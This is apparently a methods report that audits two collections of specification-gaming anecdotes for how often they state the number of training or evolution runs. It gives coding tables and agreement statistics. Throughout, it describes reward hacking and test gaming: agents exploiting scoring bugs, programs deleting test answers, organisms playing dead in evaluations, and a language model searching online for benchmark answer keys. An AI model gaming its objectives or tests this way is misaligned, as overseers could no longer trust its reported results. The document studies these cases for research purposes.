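# How often collections of specification-gaming anecdotes report the number of runs

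## The two collections, and what counts as a stated number of runs

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of an AI system without achieving what the designer intended. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

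Ten years later, the story is the first of the early cases that Rogero (2026) recounts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. But Clark and Amodei wrote about a single trained agent, and their post doesn't give the number they trained. If they trained thirty, all of them might have found the lagoon, or only one. The gap matters because writers use such stories to argue about frequency. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, called these behaviours "common" and pointed to the examples they had collected. A long list of examples shows that systems can game their objectives in many ways, but finding out how often any one system does so requires a count.

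Most of the classic stories reach readers through two collections, both from 2018. An audit can check each entry for how many times the researchers ran the experiment and in how many of those runs the exploit appeared. (An exploit is a particular way of gaming an objective, such as circling in the lagoon.) The work is mostly clerical, but numbers in these stories often count something other than runs.

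### How the collections came about

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the first collection in April 2018 and announced it in a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Krakovna merged examples from several lists into one public spreadsheet and added a form so that anyone could submit more. In the post, Krakovna thanks Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, who had already gathered many of the cases. Krakovna put the entries into a common format, shortened some of the summaries, and left out behaviour that was surprising but not a hack.

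The list held 30 examples at the start. Contributors later added 20 more through the form, and by April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. A copy of the spreadsheet in a public code repository, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. It has columns for the title, description, video or image, authors, original source and its link, and credit and its link, but none for the number of runs. The list drew on several sources, and the credits name Branwen for ten entries and Irpan and Olsson for two each, while four entries were anonymous submissions.

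The second collection is a scientific paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). It gathers stories from digital evolution, the field in which researchers evolve programs, robot controllers or simulated creatures inside a computer. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand, whereas the person who wrote a summary in Krakovna's list usually had no part in the experiment.

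Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four groups, two of which consist largely of specification gaming. In "misspecified fitness functions", the measure of success was wrong, and in "unintended debugging", a bug in the simulator or hardware made a high score possible. The other two groups cover valid solutions that nobody expected and results that resemble biology. A coder can check all 32 anecdotes for a number of runs, but should note the group beside each code, because some counts may refer to legitimate solutions rather than exploits.

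The collections also overlap. In the repository copy, 14 of the 62 entries name Lehman and colleagues, either as the credit or as the authors. Three more entries, under other credits, describe cases that are also in the paper: the two tricks in the Atari game Q\*bert, and an evolved circuit that depended on a disconnected component. Adding the two audits' results together would therefore count some stories twice.

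### Runs, seeds, replicates and rollouts

A run is one complete execution of training or evolution from its starting point. In digital evolution, a run typically starts with a population of individuals, each a candidate solution, such as a design for a walking creature. The computer scores every individual with a fitness function, the researcher's automatic measure of success. It copies high scorers more often, introducing random changes called mutations. One round of scoring and copying is a generation. A single run can include thousands of generations and an enormous number of individuals.

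In reinforcement learning, a run begins with an untrained agent, usually a neural network with random settings, and ends when training stops. After a single run, researchers can let the trained agent play as many times as they like, and each game or attempt is called a rollout.

The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices by setting where the computer's random-number formula starts. Running the same code with the same seed should give the same result, although this does not always happen in large parallel computations. Runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of one experiment, called replicates. Researchers in digital evolution often write of "replicate populations", meaning one population per run.

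Two runs of identical code can end in different strategies because early accidents reinforce themselves. In experiments that Karl Sims carried out in 1994, simulated creatures were scored on their average speed over the ground. Such a creature can score by crawling or by being tall and falling over. Suppose that in one run a tall mutant appears before anything crawls well. Its descendants fill the population, and from then on most useful mutations are those that make a tall creature taller. With another seed, a crawler may appear first, and falling may never spread. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the agent's first random moves decide which rewards it meets, and it then practises whatever earned them. A boat that happens to enter the lagoon early in training therefore learns from different rewards than one that does not.

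Lehman and colleagues report a clear case of such divergence. Richard Lenski and co-workers used Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs compete, to see whether evolution could produce a difficult logical function named EQU. It appeared in about half the replicate populations, in solutions that differed unpredictably and used from 17 to 43 instructions. In another Avida study, the populations fell into two groups, one with genomes near the ancestral length of 50 instructions and one with genomes about twice as long. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper, describes the results of current deep reinforcement learning methods as "often highly stochastic". It makes this remark in passing and gives no measurement there to support it, though the remark fits the mechanism.

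It can be unclear where a run starts. Lehman and colleagues also describe work with Aevol, another evolution simulator, in which researchers first evolved populations that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours and then increased the fitness penalty for making it. Most populations soon lost the genes for it, but some consistently kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same population. Those repeats replicate only the second stage. Their shared history explains the result, because the secretion genes in the populations that kept them often overlapped with essential genes, so evolution could hardly remove them. An entry that counts repeats of this kind needs a note saying that they all started from the same evolved population.

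### Five codes

The denominator, *n*, is the number of runs in which the exploit could have appeared, and the numerator, *k*, is the number in which it did. An entry can give both numbers, only one, a vague word instead, or nothing.

| Code | What the entry contains | Sample wording | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | *k* and *n* | "The creatures fell over in 7 of 20 runs." | Invented |
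| Denominator only | *n* without *k* | "We ran the experiment 20 times and found creatures that fell over." | Invented |
| Numerator only | *k* without *n* | "in one run of evolution" | Lehman and colleagues |
| Frequency word | A vague term in place of a number | "occasionally" | Lehman and colleagues |
| Nothing | No information about runs | "goes in a circle hitting the same targets" | *Specification Gaming Examples* |

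The numerator-only wording comes from a story about digital organisms that had to follow a nutrient trail but could not sense where it ended. In one run, they evolved a way to count steps and stopped exactly at the end. This wasn't an exploit, but the sentence is a good example of the pattern because it mentions one run without giving the total. "Occasionally" comes from the description of Peter Krcah's simulated jumpers, some of which scored well for height by growing into a static tower. The last line of the table is about the boat race again.

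Real sentences do not always fit so neatly, and a few rulings prevent arguments later.

An entry states a number of runs only if it uses a number, or a phrase such as "one run", to refer to runs. A singular noun is not enough. "The agent learned to circle" implies that at least one run showed the exploit, but every anecdote implies that, so if it were enough for "numerator only", no entry would be coded "nothing".

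A proportion without a total goes under "frequency word". The coder should still write the fraction down, because "about half the replicate experimental populations" is much more informative than "occasionally", but half of 4 and half of 400 are very different evidence. The same rule applies to "in every run" when the number of runs is missing, and to "consistently", the word Lehman and colleagues use for video-game robots that evolved a wiggle for walking up walls. If the entry gives both the total and an exact proportion, multiplying them gives *k*, and the entry has a full count.

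An entry that combines two kinds of information gets the more informative code, following the order of the table. For example, "Some of our 20 runs" has a denominator and a frequency word, so its code is "denominator only".

Entries also vary in how much they cover. The list has a single row for a game of hide-and-seek in which simulated players found four ways to abuse the physics, and only one of the four has a frequency phrase, "in rare cases". The paper's 32 anecdotes appear under 27 titled headings, some of which cover two or three anecdotes. The coder should code each exploit separately, give the entry the best of those codes, and state the unit next to every total. Otherwise two careful people can audit the same paper and report different denominators.

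Coding is based only on the words of the entry. If a coder remembers that the original paper reports ten seeds, that is a recovered count and belongs in a separate column. Coding a number as stated does not mean that the number is true. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story of a neural network that the army wanted to find tanks, but that supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. One telling from 2008 gives exact figures of 200 photographs, with half held back for testing. Branwen searched for years for a primary source and concluded that the events had probably never happened.

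### Numbers that count something else

Most mistakes in an audit of this kind will come from mistaking a count of something else for a count of runs. A number can be a count of runs only if repeating the whole training or evolution from scratch would have raised it by one.

"After 5,000 generations" fails the check because it gives the length of a run. Lehman and colleagues use the phrase for Adrian Thompson's experiment, in which evolution configured a chip to tell two signals apart. Another run would have had its own generations, so the reader can't tell from the phrase how many runs there were. The ten simulated seconds for which Sims's creatures moved and the cap of 100,000 frames on a game of Q\*bert are also lengths, on a smaller scale.

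Counts of individuals cause more trouble, because they are often large and can be mistaken for repeated evidence. One entry in the list describes a strategy game in which "several AIs" developed ways to crash the program, since a crash saved them from losing. Those AIs may all have belonged to one evolving population. In a story about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with stored correct answers. One candidate deleted those answers, and with nothing left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. Counting perfect scores would have counted one accidental deletion as dozens of successes.

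The phrase "in some rollouts" comes from the list's entry on *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their agent learned to dodge fireballs inside a simulation generated by a neural network, and it found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from firing at all. The phrase describes how reliably one trained agent used its trick, and exact figures would not change that. A hypothetical entry that read "the agent used the bug in 90 of 100 games" would be excellent evidence about that agent, but evidence from only one run about what another agent, trained from a new seed, would do. Such an entry gets "nothing" for runs, and the 90 of 100 goes into a field for rollouts.

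The list also has an entry on Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, which won a fleet-design tournament "two years in a row" with fleets that exploited loopholes in the rules. The entry gives the number of competitions but not the number of times Lenat ran the program before either of them.

Some nouns are ambiguous. "Experiments" often means designs. Krcah's "first set of experiments" and the next set used different fitness functions, so they are two conditions, each with its own unknown number of runs. "Cases" can mean runs, individuals, episodes or mutations. In the hide-and-seek entry, the players "in rare cases" learn to grab a box and run away with it forever. The cases are probably training runs, since the sentence is about what the players learn, but a reader could take them for episodes. The entry's code is "frequency word" with a query beside it.

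The meaning of "run" has also changed. Much of the recent work on gaming concerns language models that a company has trained once and that testers then try on many tasks. Rogero cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and searched for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answer key, "in independent runs". Each of these runs is an attempt by the same finished model, which older work would call a rollout. The eighteen attempts include only the times the model tried to recover the key, and Rogero's sentence omits the larger number of times it could have tried.

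Percentages can lead to a similar mistake. Rogero also reports that the software company Cursor had an automated auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark, and that 63 percent of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer. The percentage applies only to the successful solutions, not to all 731 attempts, and the sentence doesn't give the number of successes, so readers can't calculate *k* from it.

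### The second coder and the dated copy

One person applying these rules will make mistakes, so a second coder should repeat the work without seeing the first set of codes. For each entry, both should copy out the exact phrase on which the code rests, so that any disagreement can be traced to specific words. The second coder should mainly check what each number and each "sometimes" refers to. Entries coded "nothing" also need a second reading, since a short phrase in a long description is easy to miss. Lehman and colleagues give a good test case when they write that Tom Ray's artificial world Tierra produced complex ecologies "the very first time it ran without crashing". One coder might call that one run out of one, while another might object that Ray surely ran the system again and that the later results are missing. The second reading is safer, so the sentence counts as "numerator only".

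Raw agreement between the coders will look better than it is. Most entries in these collections have no count at all, and two people who wrote "nothing" almost every time would agree almost every time, whether or not they had read a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of entries on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In an invented case with only two options, "nothing" and "something", each coder chooses "nothing" for 90 percent of entries. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the coders agree on 95 percent of entries, kappa is 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72, which is decent but much less impressive than 95 percent. With so few entries in dispute, they are worth printing too.

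Both coders must also work from the same text, which takes some care for Krakovna's list because the spreadsheet has lost entries as well as gained them. Two entries that were reported in November 2018 are not in the repository copy. Mind Matters (2018) quoted one about a self-driving car that learned to spin in circles when rewarded for speed, and Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) described another about a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to look for rulers in the photographs.

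The wording of entries also changes. Mind Matters quoted an entry on a robot arm "trained to slide a block to a target position", and the copy adds the name of the training method to the same entry. In a text of her blog post from March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew for help with "more structured and informative descriptions", so there was probably a good deal of rewriting. Any rewrite can add or remove a phrase like "in rare cases", which would change how the entry is coded.

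A snapshot, meaning a dated copy of the list, fixes the text, but the date has to be that of the contents. The repository copy was stored in April 2024, but its newest source is a paper from 2021, and the accompanying note gives the spreadsheet's address but not the download date. The copy also lacks some entries about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that readers have since quoted from the live list. This suggests a date well before 2024, but it is not conclusive because entries disappear from the list. The most accurate label is therefore "between 2021 and April 2024". Lehman and colleagues' paper is more stable, but it went through preprint versions before a journal published it in 2020, so an audit should record which version the coders read.

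## What the specification-gaming list says about runs

This audit uses the repository copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, because the live version would not open. The totals below cover only that copy.

The copy is a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. It has 62 entries on 74 lines. Two of the lines are headings, and four entries contain line breaks that add ten lines in total. Counting every line below the headings as an entry would give 72.

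The file is undated, but its top line links to a separate list of "goal misgeneralisation examples". Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which a system can pursue the wrong goal even though its specification rewarded only the right one. DeepMind (2022) published a post on the subject in October 2022, so the copy was probably made in about 2022 or later. Sixty of the 62 entries are dated 2019 or earlier, and the other two are a 2021 paper and an undated tweet. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in April 2020 that they had collected around 60 examples. These were probably nearly the same examples, so the audit covers most of the evidence they cited when they called these behaviours "common".

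Five of the eight columns are about where a story came from, and every entry links to an original source. Twenty-eight entries also have a video or picture of the exploit, but a clip of a creature falling over doesn't show how many other runs produced creatures that walked. Only the description could give the number of runs, and most descriptions are one sentence long.

### The totals

| Code | Entries |
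|---|---|
| Full count | 0 |
| Denominator only | 0 |
| Numerator only | 0 |
| Frequency word | 1, with a query |
| Nothing | 61 |
| **Total** | **62** |

None of the 62 entries gives a number of runs, not even "one run". Only the hide-and-seek entry indicates frequency, with the phrase "in rare cases". Its code is marked with a query because "cases" might mean episodes of play rather than runs. If it does, no entry on the list has any information about frequency across runs.

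Counting exploits instead of entries gives much the same result. Hide-and-seek covers four exploits and an entry called "Playing dumb" covers two, so the 62 entries contain 66 exploits. One has a frequency word, and the other 65 have no information about frequency. A stricter coder might also split an entry on a simulated runner that learned hopping, "pigeon jumps" and diving, which would make 68. The first three rows remain zero under any of these counts, and the zeros have no sampling error because the audit covered every entry in the copy.

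A keyword search gives a poor picture of how often the descriptions report the number of runs. "Seed" appears in none of them. "Replicate" appears in one, about digital organisms that copy themselves. "Run" appears in four. The first three are about players who run at a wall, a simulated skeleton that learns to run, and a program that runs out of memory. Only the fourth, "Ceiling", uses the word as a noun for something a computer does. A genetic algorithm, a form of digital evolution, had to make a creature stick to the ceiling, and it scored each creature on its average height "during the run". That run is one creature's turn in the simulator, and a single run of evolution contains many of these turns.

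### Phrases that look like counts

Eight phrases in the copy could pass for information about runs.

| Phrase | Entry | What it refers to | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in rare cases" | Hide-and-seek | Probably training runs, possibly episodes | Frequency word, with a query |
| "in some rollouts" | World Models | Episodes played by one agent | Nothing |
| "several AIs" | Strategy game beta testing | Evolved players, perhaps all from one population | Nothing |
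| "some percentage of the time" | Playing dumb | How often organisms slip through a test | Nothing |
| "two years in a row" | Eurisko - fleet | Tournaments | Nothing |
| "one species" | Indolent Cannibals | A species inside a simulated world | Nothing |
| "usually" | Text generator | The expected effect of a different bug | Nothing |
| "during the run" | Ceiling | One creature's turn in the simulator | Nothing |

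The phrase "some percentage of the time" is the easiest to misread because it sounds like a success rate with the figure left out. A researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" in it. When the researcher randomised the test's inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only with a certain probability, so they sometimes passed the test. The percentage describes how often organisms that have already evolved this trick perform those tasks. Even an exact figure would leave the number of populations unknown, because it could come from a single one. The entry also covers two conditions, before and after the change to the test,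 and each would need its own count.

The original paper, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), confirms that "in some rollouts" refers to episodes. It includes the short program for a rollout, in which one controller, the part of the agent that chooses actions, plays until the episode ends. In the fireball game, a rollout lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the agent survives for more than 750 steps on average over 100 consecutive rollouts. For a car-racing task in the same paper, the researchers recorded 10,000 rollouts from an agent acting at random, before they had trained anything, so "some rollouts" could mean a handful or thousands.

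The word "usually" appears in the entry about a language model that learned to write obscene text. A coding error reversed the sign of the model's reward, so training reinforced the outputs it should have discouraged. According to the entry, this "would usually produce incoherent text", but the same error also reversed a penalty that affected how natural the text was, and the model stayed fluent. "Usually" therefore describes the effect of the first reversal alone, not how often the two together lead to obscene text.

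In the simulation where giving birth required no energy, "one species" came to live largely by eating its own young. The phrase gives the number of species that behaved this way, presumably within one world, but the number of worlds is missing. Another run of the same world might have produced three such species or none. A coder could mistakenly choose "numerator only" here because the phrase contains a count.

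Plural nouns are even weaker evidence. Thirteen descriptions attribute the exploit to "creatures", "agents", "neural nets" or some other plural, which might suggest that it appeared more than once. One mentions "creatures" that clip one leg into another and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same case, from the same 2019 video, as "a simulated robot" that hooked its legs together, so the choice of singular or plural evidently depended on the writer.

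One entry, "Model-based planner", could not have a run count in its present form because it is a general observation about many experiments. It covers a family of methods in which an agent plans its actions with a learned model of the world. According to the entry, these planners tend to choose routes through the parts of the world that the model represents worst. A coder would have to choose one experiment before looking for its number of runs.

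The two phrases that come closest to a frequency, "in rare cases" and "in some rollouts", are both in text that the list quotes from the original source. Only 12 of the 62 descriptions quote a full sentence or more, and the other 50 are almost entirely summary. Quotation may preserve small qualifications that a summary would drop, but two phrases are too few to establish this. A reader copied the World Models passage from an earlier version of the list into a separate forum thread with the same title as Krakovna's announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and the passage already included "in some rollouts".

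### Where the stories were first told

If the entries don't give the number of runs, a reader can check the original sources next, though the kind of source limits what they could find.

| Original source | Entries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 43 | All those not named below |
| Blog post or other web page | 9 | Boat race, Evolved creatures - suffocation, Goal classifiers, Hide-and-seek, Long legs, Minitaur, Montezuma's Revenge - key, Pancake, Sonic |
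| Video | 3 | Ceiling, Evolved creatures - self-intersection, Player Disappearance |
| News or magazine article | 3 | Eurisko - authorship, Eurisko - fleet, Superweapons |
| Forum comment or bug report | 2 | Timing attack, Block moving |
| Slides | 1 | Go pass |
| Tweet | 1 | Roomba |
| **Total** | **62** | |

Nineteen entries, or 31 percent, rest on something other than a paper, though a few entries could be classified differently. Hide-and-seek and "Long legs" link to web pages, but both pieces of work also exist as papers, and counting them as papers would reduce the 19 to 17. Three entries ("Road Runner", "Robot hand" and the one on the game Pong) name a paper but link to a blog post about it, and "Football" names a conference presentation but links to a paper. Counting these four as informal sources would raise the 19 to 23. Papers therefore account for between 39 and 45 of the entries,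 depending on how these six are classified.

The number of runs is most likely to appear in a paper, which normally has a methods section, and often an appendix, where it would belong. However, that number may apply to the main results, while the exploit is mentioned in only a sentence of the discussion. There are only 34 papers to check for the 43 entries, because Karl Sims's 1994 paper on simulated creatures and a 2018 paper on learning from human preferences account for three entries each, and five more papers account for two each.

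One of those five is the paper by Lehman and colleagues, the other collection in this audit. The list cites it as the original source for two stories, one about a program that placed carbon atoms on top of one another and one about a tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents. If the paper doesn't report the number of runs for these stories, the list has no earlier source to check.

Blog posts vary more, since nobody expects them to have a methods section. The hide-and-seek entry links to OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, which is fuller than most. It compares training at several batch sizes (the amount of experience the system processes before each update) and reports that the two smallest never reached the fourth stage of play in the time allowed. The team must have trained more than once, but the post doesn't give the number of repeats at each size. The part on surprising behaviours is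 a short general paragraph followed by material that loads separately, which a text-only copy of the page omits. Because the source is mostly clips, an archived copy could look complete but lack the words "in rare cases". The post does at least mention a paper, while a hobbyist's page about a pancake-tossing robot may have no further documentation.

If the source is a video, any count of runs is likely to be in the narration or on the screen, so somebody has to watch the whole video or find a transcript. Slides leave out what the speaker said, and a speaker might well mention how many times the program learned to pass forever at Go without putting the number on a slide.

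Press articles describe experiments secondhand. Both Eurisko entries link to the same 1984 magazine article, but one gives its author as "Lenat, 1983", so a coder sorting by the authors column could easily mistake it for one of Lenat's own publications and expect experimental details. The "Superweapons" entry comes from a news story about a commercial video game in which computer-controlled pilots began to use impossibly strong weapons, apparently because a networking fault merged the properties of different guns. The description doesn't indicate that anyone was training the pilots, so there may have been no runs to count, only many encounters with players.

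That leaves the comment, the bug report and the tweet. The tweet's author connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not touching its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because the Roomba has no bumpers on the back. The story may well be true, but a reader would probably have to ask the author whether this happened on the first attempt or the fifth. The same probably goes for the comment about a program that worked out the labels of images from where they were stored on a hard drive. Short messages like these have no appendix, and their authors can delete them at any time.

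### The later format

Krakovna has continued to work on the list. The copy of the announcement that Longterm Wiki preserved in March 2026 still links to a live spreadsheet and invites new examples. Later versions of the list split the old description into an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. In the Lego-stacking case, as Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the intended goal was to put a red block on top of a blue one, the behaviour was flipping the red block over, and the misspecified goal was the height of the red block's bottom face.

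These fields make an entry much easier to understand because they separate what the designer wanted from what the designer rewarded, but none of them is for the number of runs. A contributor who knew the number would have to include it in the description of the behaviour, perhaps as "in 4 of 10 runs, the arm flipped the block" (an invented figure), and the three headings wouldn't prompt anyone to do so.

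The obscene text generator is the only case in the repository copy about a modern language model. The live list later gained others, including some about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Conversations are the natural unit to count for a public chatbot, so an audit of the live list would need the separate field for rollouts far more often than this one did.

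## What the digital-evolution anecdotes say about runs

The first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* give somewhat more information about runs than the summaries in Krakovna's list, but none has a full count or a denominator. Two mention a single run, five have a frequency word or a rough fraction, and the other 25 have no information about runs. These totals are for the 2020 version in the journal *Artificial Life*.

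### Thirty-two anecdotes under 27 headings

Lehman and colleagues don't number their 32 anecdotes. One heading, "Absurdly Thick Lenses, Impossible Superposition, and Geological Disarray", covers three unrelated projects, so a coder has to decide where one anecdote ends and the next begins.

The audit counts each team's work under a heading as one anecdote, so the lens heading yields three anecdotes and three other headings yield two each. It counts Adrian Thompson's evolved chip as part of the story it accompanies, because Lehman and colleagues mention the chip only as a comparison and Thompson is not a co-author. This gives 32 anecdotes, eight in each of the article's four groups. The total matches the published figure, but that may be luck, because Lehman and colleagues reported 27 in an early preprint, where the same rule gives 30.

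The lens, carbon and geology stories also moved from the bugs in the preprint to the misspecified fitness functions in the journal version. Both groups consist largely of exploits, so the move doesn't affect a comparison between exploits and everything else.

The organisers chose the stories from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. If each submission held one anecdote, about 36 percent were included. Their account of the selection doesn't give the criteria or the number of submissions in each group. The 90 submissions shouldn't be used as a denominator for how often evolution games its objective, because the organisers had asked for anecdotes. A researcher whose experiments had all gone to plan had little to send, and nobody counted those experiments. The selection could also have favoured rare exploits, because a freak result makes a good story, or recurring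 ones, because an exploit that turns up in every run is harder to miss.

### The exploit groups

In the table below, the first eight rows are misspecified fitness functions and the last eight are unintended debugging.

| Story | Closest wording to a count | What the wording describes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims: falling instead of walking | "Some even performed somersaults" | Creatures | Nothing |
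| Krcah: towers and poles instead of jumping | "occasionally" | Results of one setup | Frequency word |
| GenProg: three ways to cheat software tests | "many perfectly fit solutions" | Candidate programs | Nothing |
| Networks that ignored which food they saw | "high-performing neural networks" | Individuals | Nothing |
| Organisms that played dead | "a 50% chance" | Passing one test | Nothing |
| Lens over 20 metres thick | "by a factor of two" | Quality of the design | Nothing |
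| Carbon atoms on one point | "qualitatively similar" | Result after a repair to the model | Nothing |
| Impossible rock layers | "very high scores" | Fitness | Nothing |
| Sims: free energy in swimming and jumping | "some creatures" | Creatures | Nothing |
| Soft robots that vibrated through the floor | "Creatures evolved" | Creatures | Nothing |
| Tic-tac-toe player that crashed opponents | "a lot of wins" | Matches | Nothing |
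| Feldt: aircraft brake | "almost immediately" | Speed of evolution | Nothing |
| NERO: robots that walked up walls | "consistently" | Repeated evolution of the trick | Frequency word |
| Q\*bert: two scoring bugs | "many times" | The score counter rolling over | Nothing |
| Gripper forced open | "a wide variety of controllers" | Intended output of the search | Nothing |
| Robot arm with a dead motor | "five times as long" | Duration | Nothing |

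Krcah's creatures are the best documented of the 16. In the first set of experiments, fitness was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. These experiments produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and "occasionally" a tall, motionless tower. "Occasionally" could mean one tower in 5 runs or one in 100. Krcah then changed the fitness function to reward lifting whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air. The anecdote attributes this trick to "some evolved individuals", but these could all have come from one population, so the phrase doesn't show how many runs produced the trick. A reader therefore can't tell whether the change made cheating rarer or more common.

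The strongest frequency word in the exploit groups is "consistently", which appears in the anecdote about the wall-climbing wiggle in NERO. Robots in this game evolve during play, and players put up walls so that the robots learn to go around them. A run here would be one training session, and the developers could have meant a few sessions or hundreds.

In Feldt's story, nearly perfect solutions appeared "almost immediately". That phrase describes the speed of the search, and a single run could justify it, though a quick reader might put it in the same class. Feldt wanted software that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier, and expected the search to take many generations. It was quick because very large forces overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and sometimes came out as zero. The preprint by Lehman and colleagues, but not the journal version, adds that the solutions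 "differed greatly in how they solved the problem", so Feldt evidently had several to compare, perhaps from several runs.

The GenProg story opens by saying that evolution "often" finds loopholes in tests written by people. That "often" covers every project that used GenProg, so it isn't a frequency for any one of them. The three exploits that follow (returning an empty list, deleting the correct answers, and sleeping to avoid a limit on computing time) come from different projects, and the story doesn't report how often any of them occurred.

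A coder could misread both robot-arm anecdotes. The researchers with the crippled gripper used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that collects the best controller it can find for each of many kinds of behaviour. A single run can therefore return many controllers, so even an exact count of those that forced the gripper open would not be a count of runs. With the other arm, evolution took five times as long as before because a bug in the new simulator version had disabled the main motor. The researchers must have compared at least one run before the change with one after it, but those runs took place under different conditions. This arm also did what the researchers asked, reaching its target by whipping its elbow around, so its behaviour is hardly an exploit.

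Counted one by one, the 16 stories contain 23 exploits, if both arms are included. Two have a frequency word, and 21 have nothing.

### The other two groups

The remaining stories are about valid solutions that nobody expected (the first eight rows) and parallels with biology (the last eight).

| Story | Closest wording to a count | What the wording describes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-counting organism | "in one run of evolution" | Runs | Numerator only |
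| Robot that walked on its elbows | "0% of the time" | Foot contact | Nothing |
| Robots that misled or hid from rivals | "In some cases" | Probably runs, possibly groups of robots | Frequency word, with a query |
| Impossibly small program, with Thompson's chip | "all possible cases" | Inputs to one program | Nothing |
| Light-seeking robots that spun | "often" | Robots | Nothing |
| Car bred from an alien face | "in short order" | Speed | Nothing |
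| Tables and dance music | "multiple elegant designs" | Designs | Nothing |
| Evolved art in a museum | "35.5% of submissions" | Entries in an art contest | Nothing |
| Soft robots with muscles and bones | "a small sample" | Ways of moving | Nothing |
| Tierra: parasites and ecologies | "the very first time it ran without crashing" | Runs | Numerator only |
| Useless fin on a swimmer | "sometimes" | Creatures | Nothing |
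| Avida: doubled genomes | "two types of populations" | Types | Nothing |
| Avida: the EQU function | "about half the replicate experimental populations" | Runs | Frequency word |
| Aevol: genome size and mutation rate | "statistically viable" | Strength of other results | Nothing |
| Programs that filled with junk code | "Once in a while" | Mutations | Nothing |
| Aevol: cooperation genes | "most populations" | Runs of a second stage | Frequency word |

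The story of the step-counting organism omits only the total number of runs. The original paper, *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013), gives that total as 50 populations.

The EQU anecdote gives neither the number of runs in which the function evolved nor the total number of runs, but a reader can tell from its frequency word that the result was neither a fluke nor a certainty. That is arguably more informative than "in one run", yet the coding scheme ranks "in one run" higher, because it places "numerator only" above "frequency word".

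The Tierra anecdote omits both the later runs and the earlier attempts that crashed, which the phrase "without crashing" excludes. Tom Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, and the anecdote's point is that it took only one working run.

The anecdote about cooperation genes needs more numbers than any other, because the researchers repeated the experiment's second stage many times from the same starting populations. A full count would give the number of starting populations, how many of them kept the genes, and the number of repeats for each. An invented example is "8 of 40 starting populations kept the genes in all 10 repeats". The anecdote uses "most", "some" and "many times" instead of these three numbers.

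The grouping involves some judgment. The junk-code story is in the biology group, but it includes a case in which researchers let the mutation rate evolve, hoping for better results, and it evolved to zero. A coder could reasonably call that an exploit. The story also has no run information, so moving it to the exploit group would slightly widen the gap between exploits and the rest.

### Whether the research question explains the difference

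| Code | Misspecified fitness | Unintended debugging | Exceeded expectations | Convergence with biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denominator only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numerator only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Frequency word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** | **8** | **8** | **32** |

Two of the 16 exploit stories include some information about runs, compared with five of the other 16. This difference is modest. If seven stories were picked at random from the 32, two or fewer would be exploit stories about 20 percent of the time. The quality of the information differs more clearly, because both mentions of a single run and the only fraction are in the other stories.

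A natural explanation is that those stories came from experiments designed to measure how often something evolves, so the frequency was part of the result. The EQU story fits this explanation well. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked how complex features can originate at all, and their abstract reports that populations "often evolved" complex logic functions, which they could not have established with one population.

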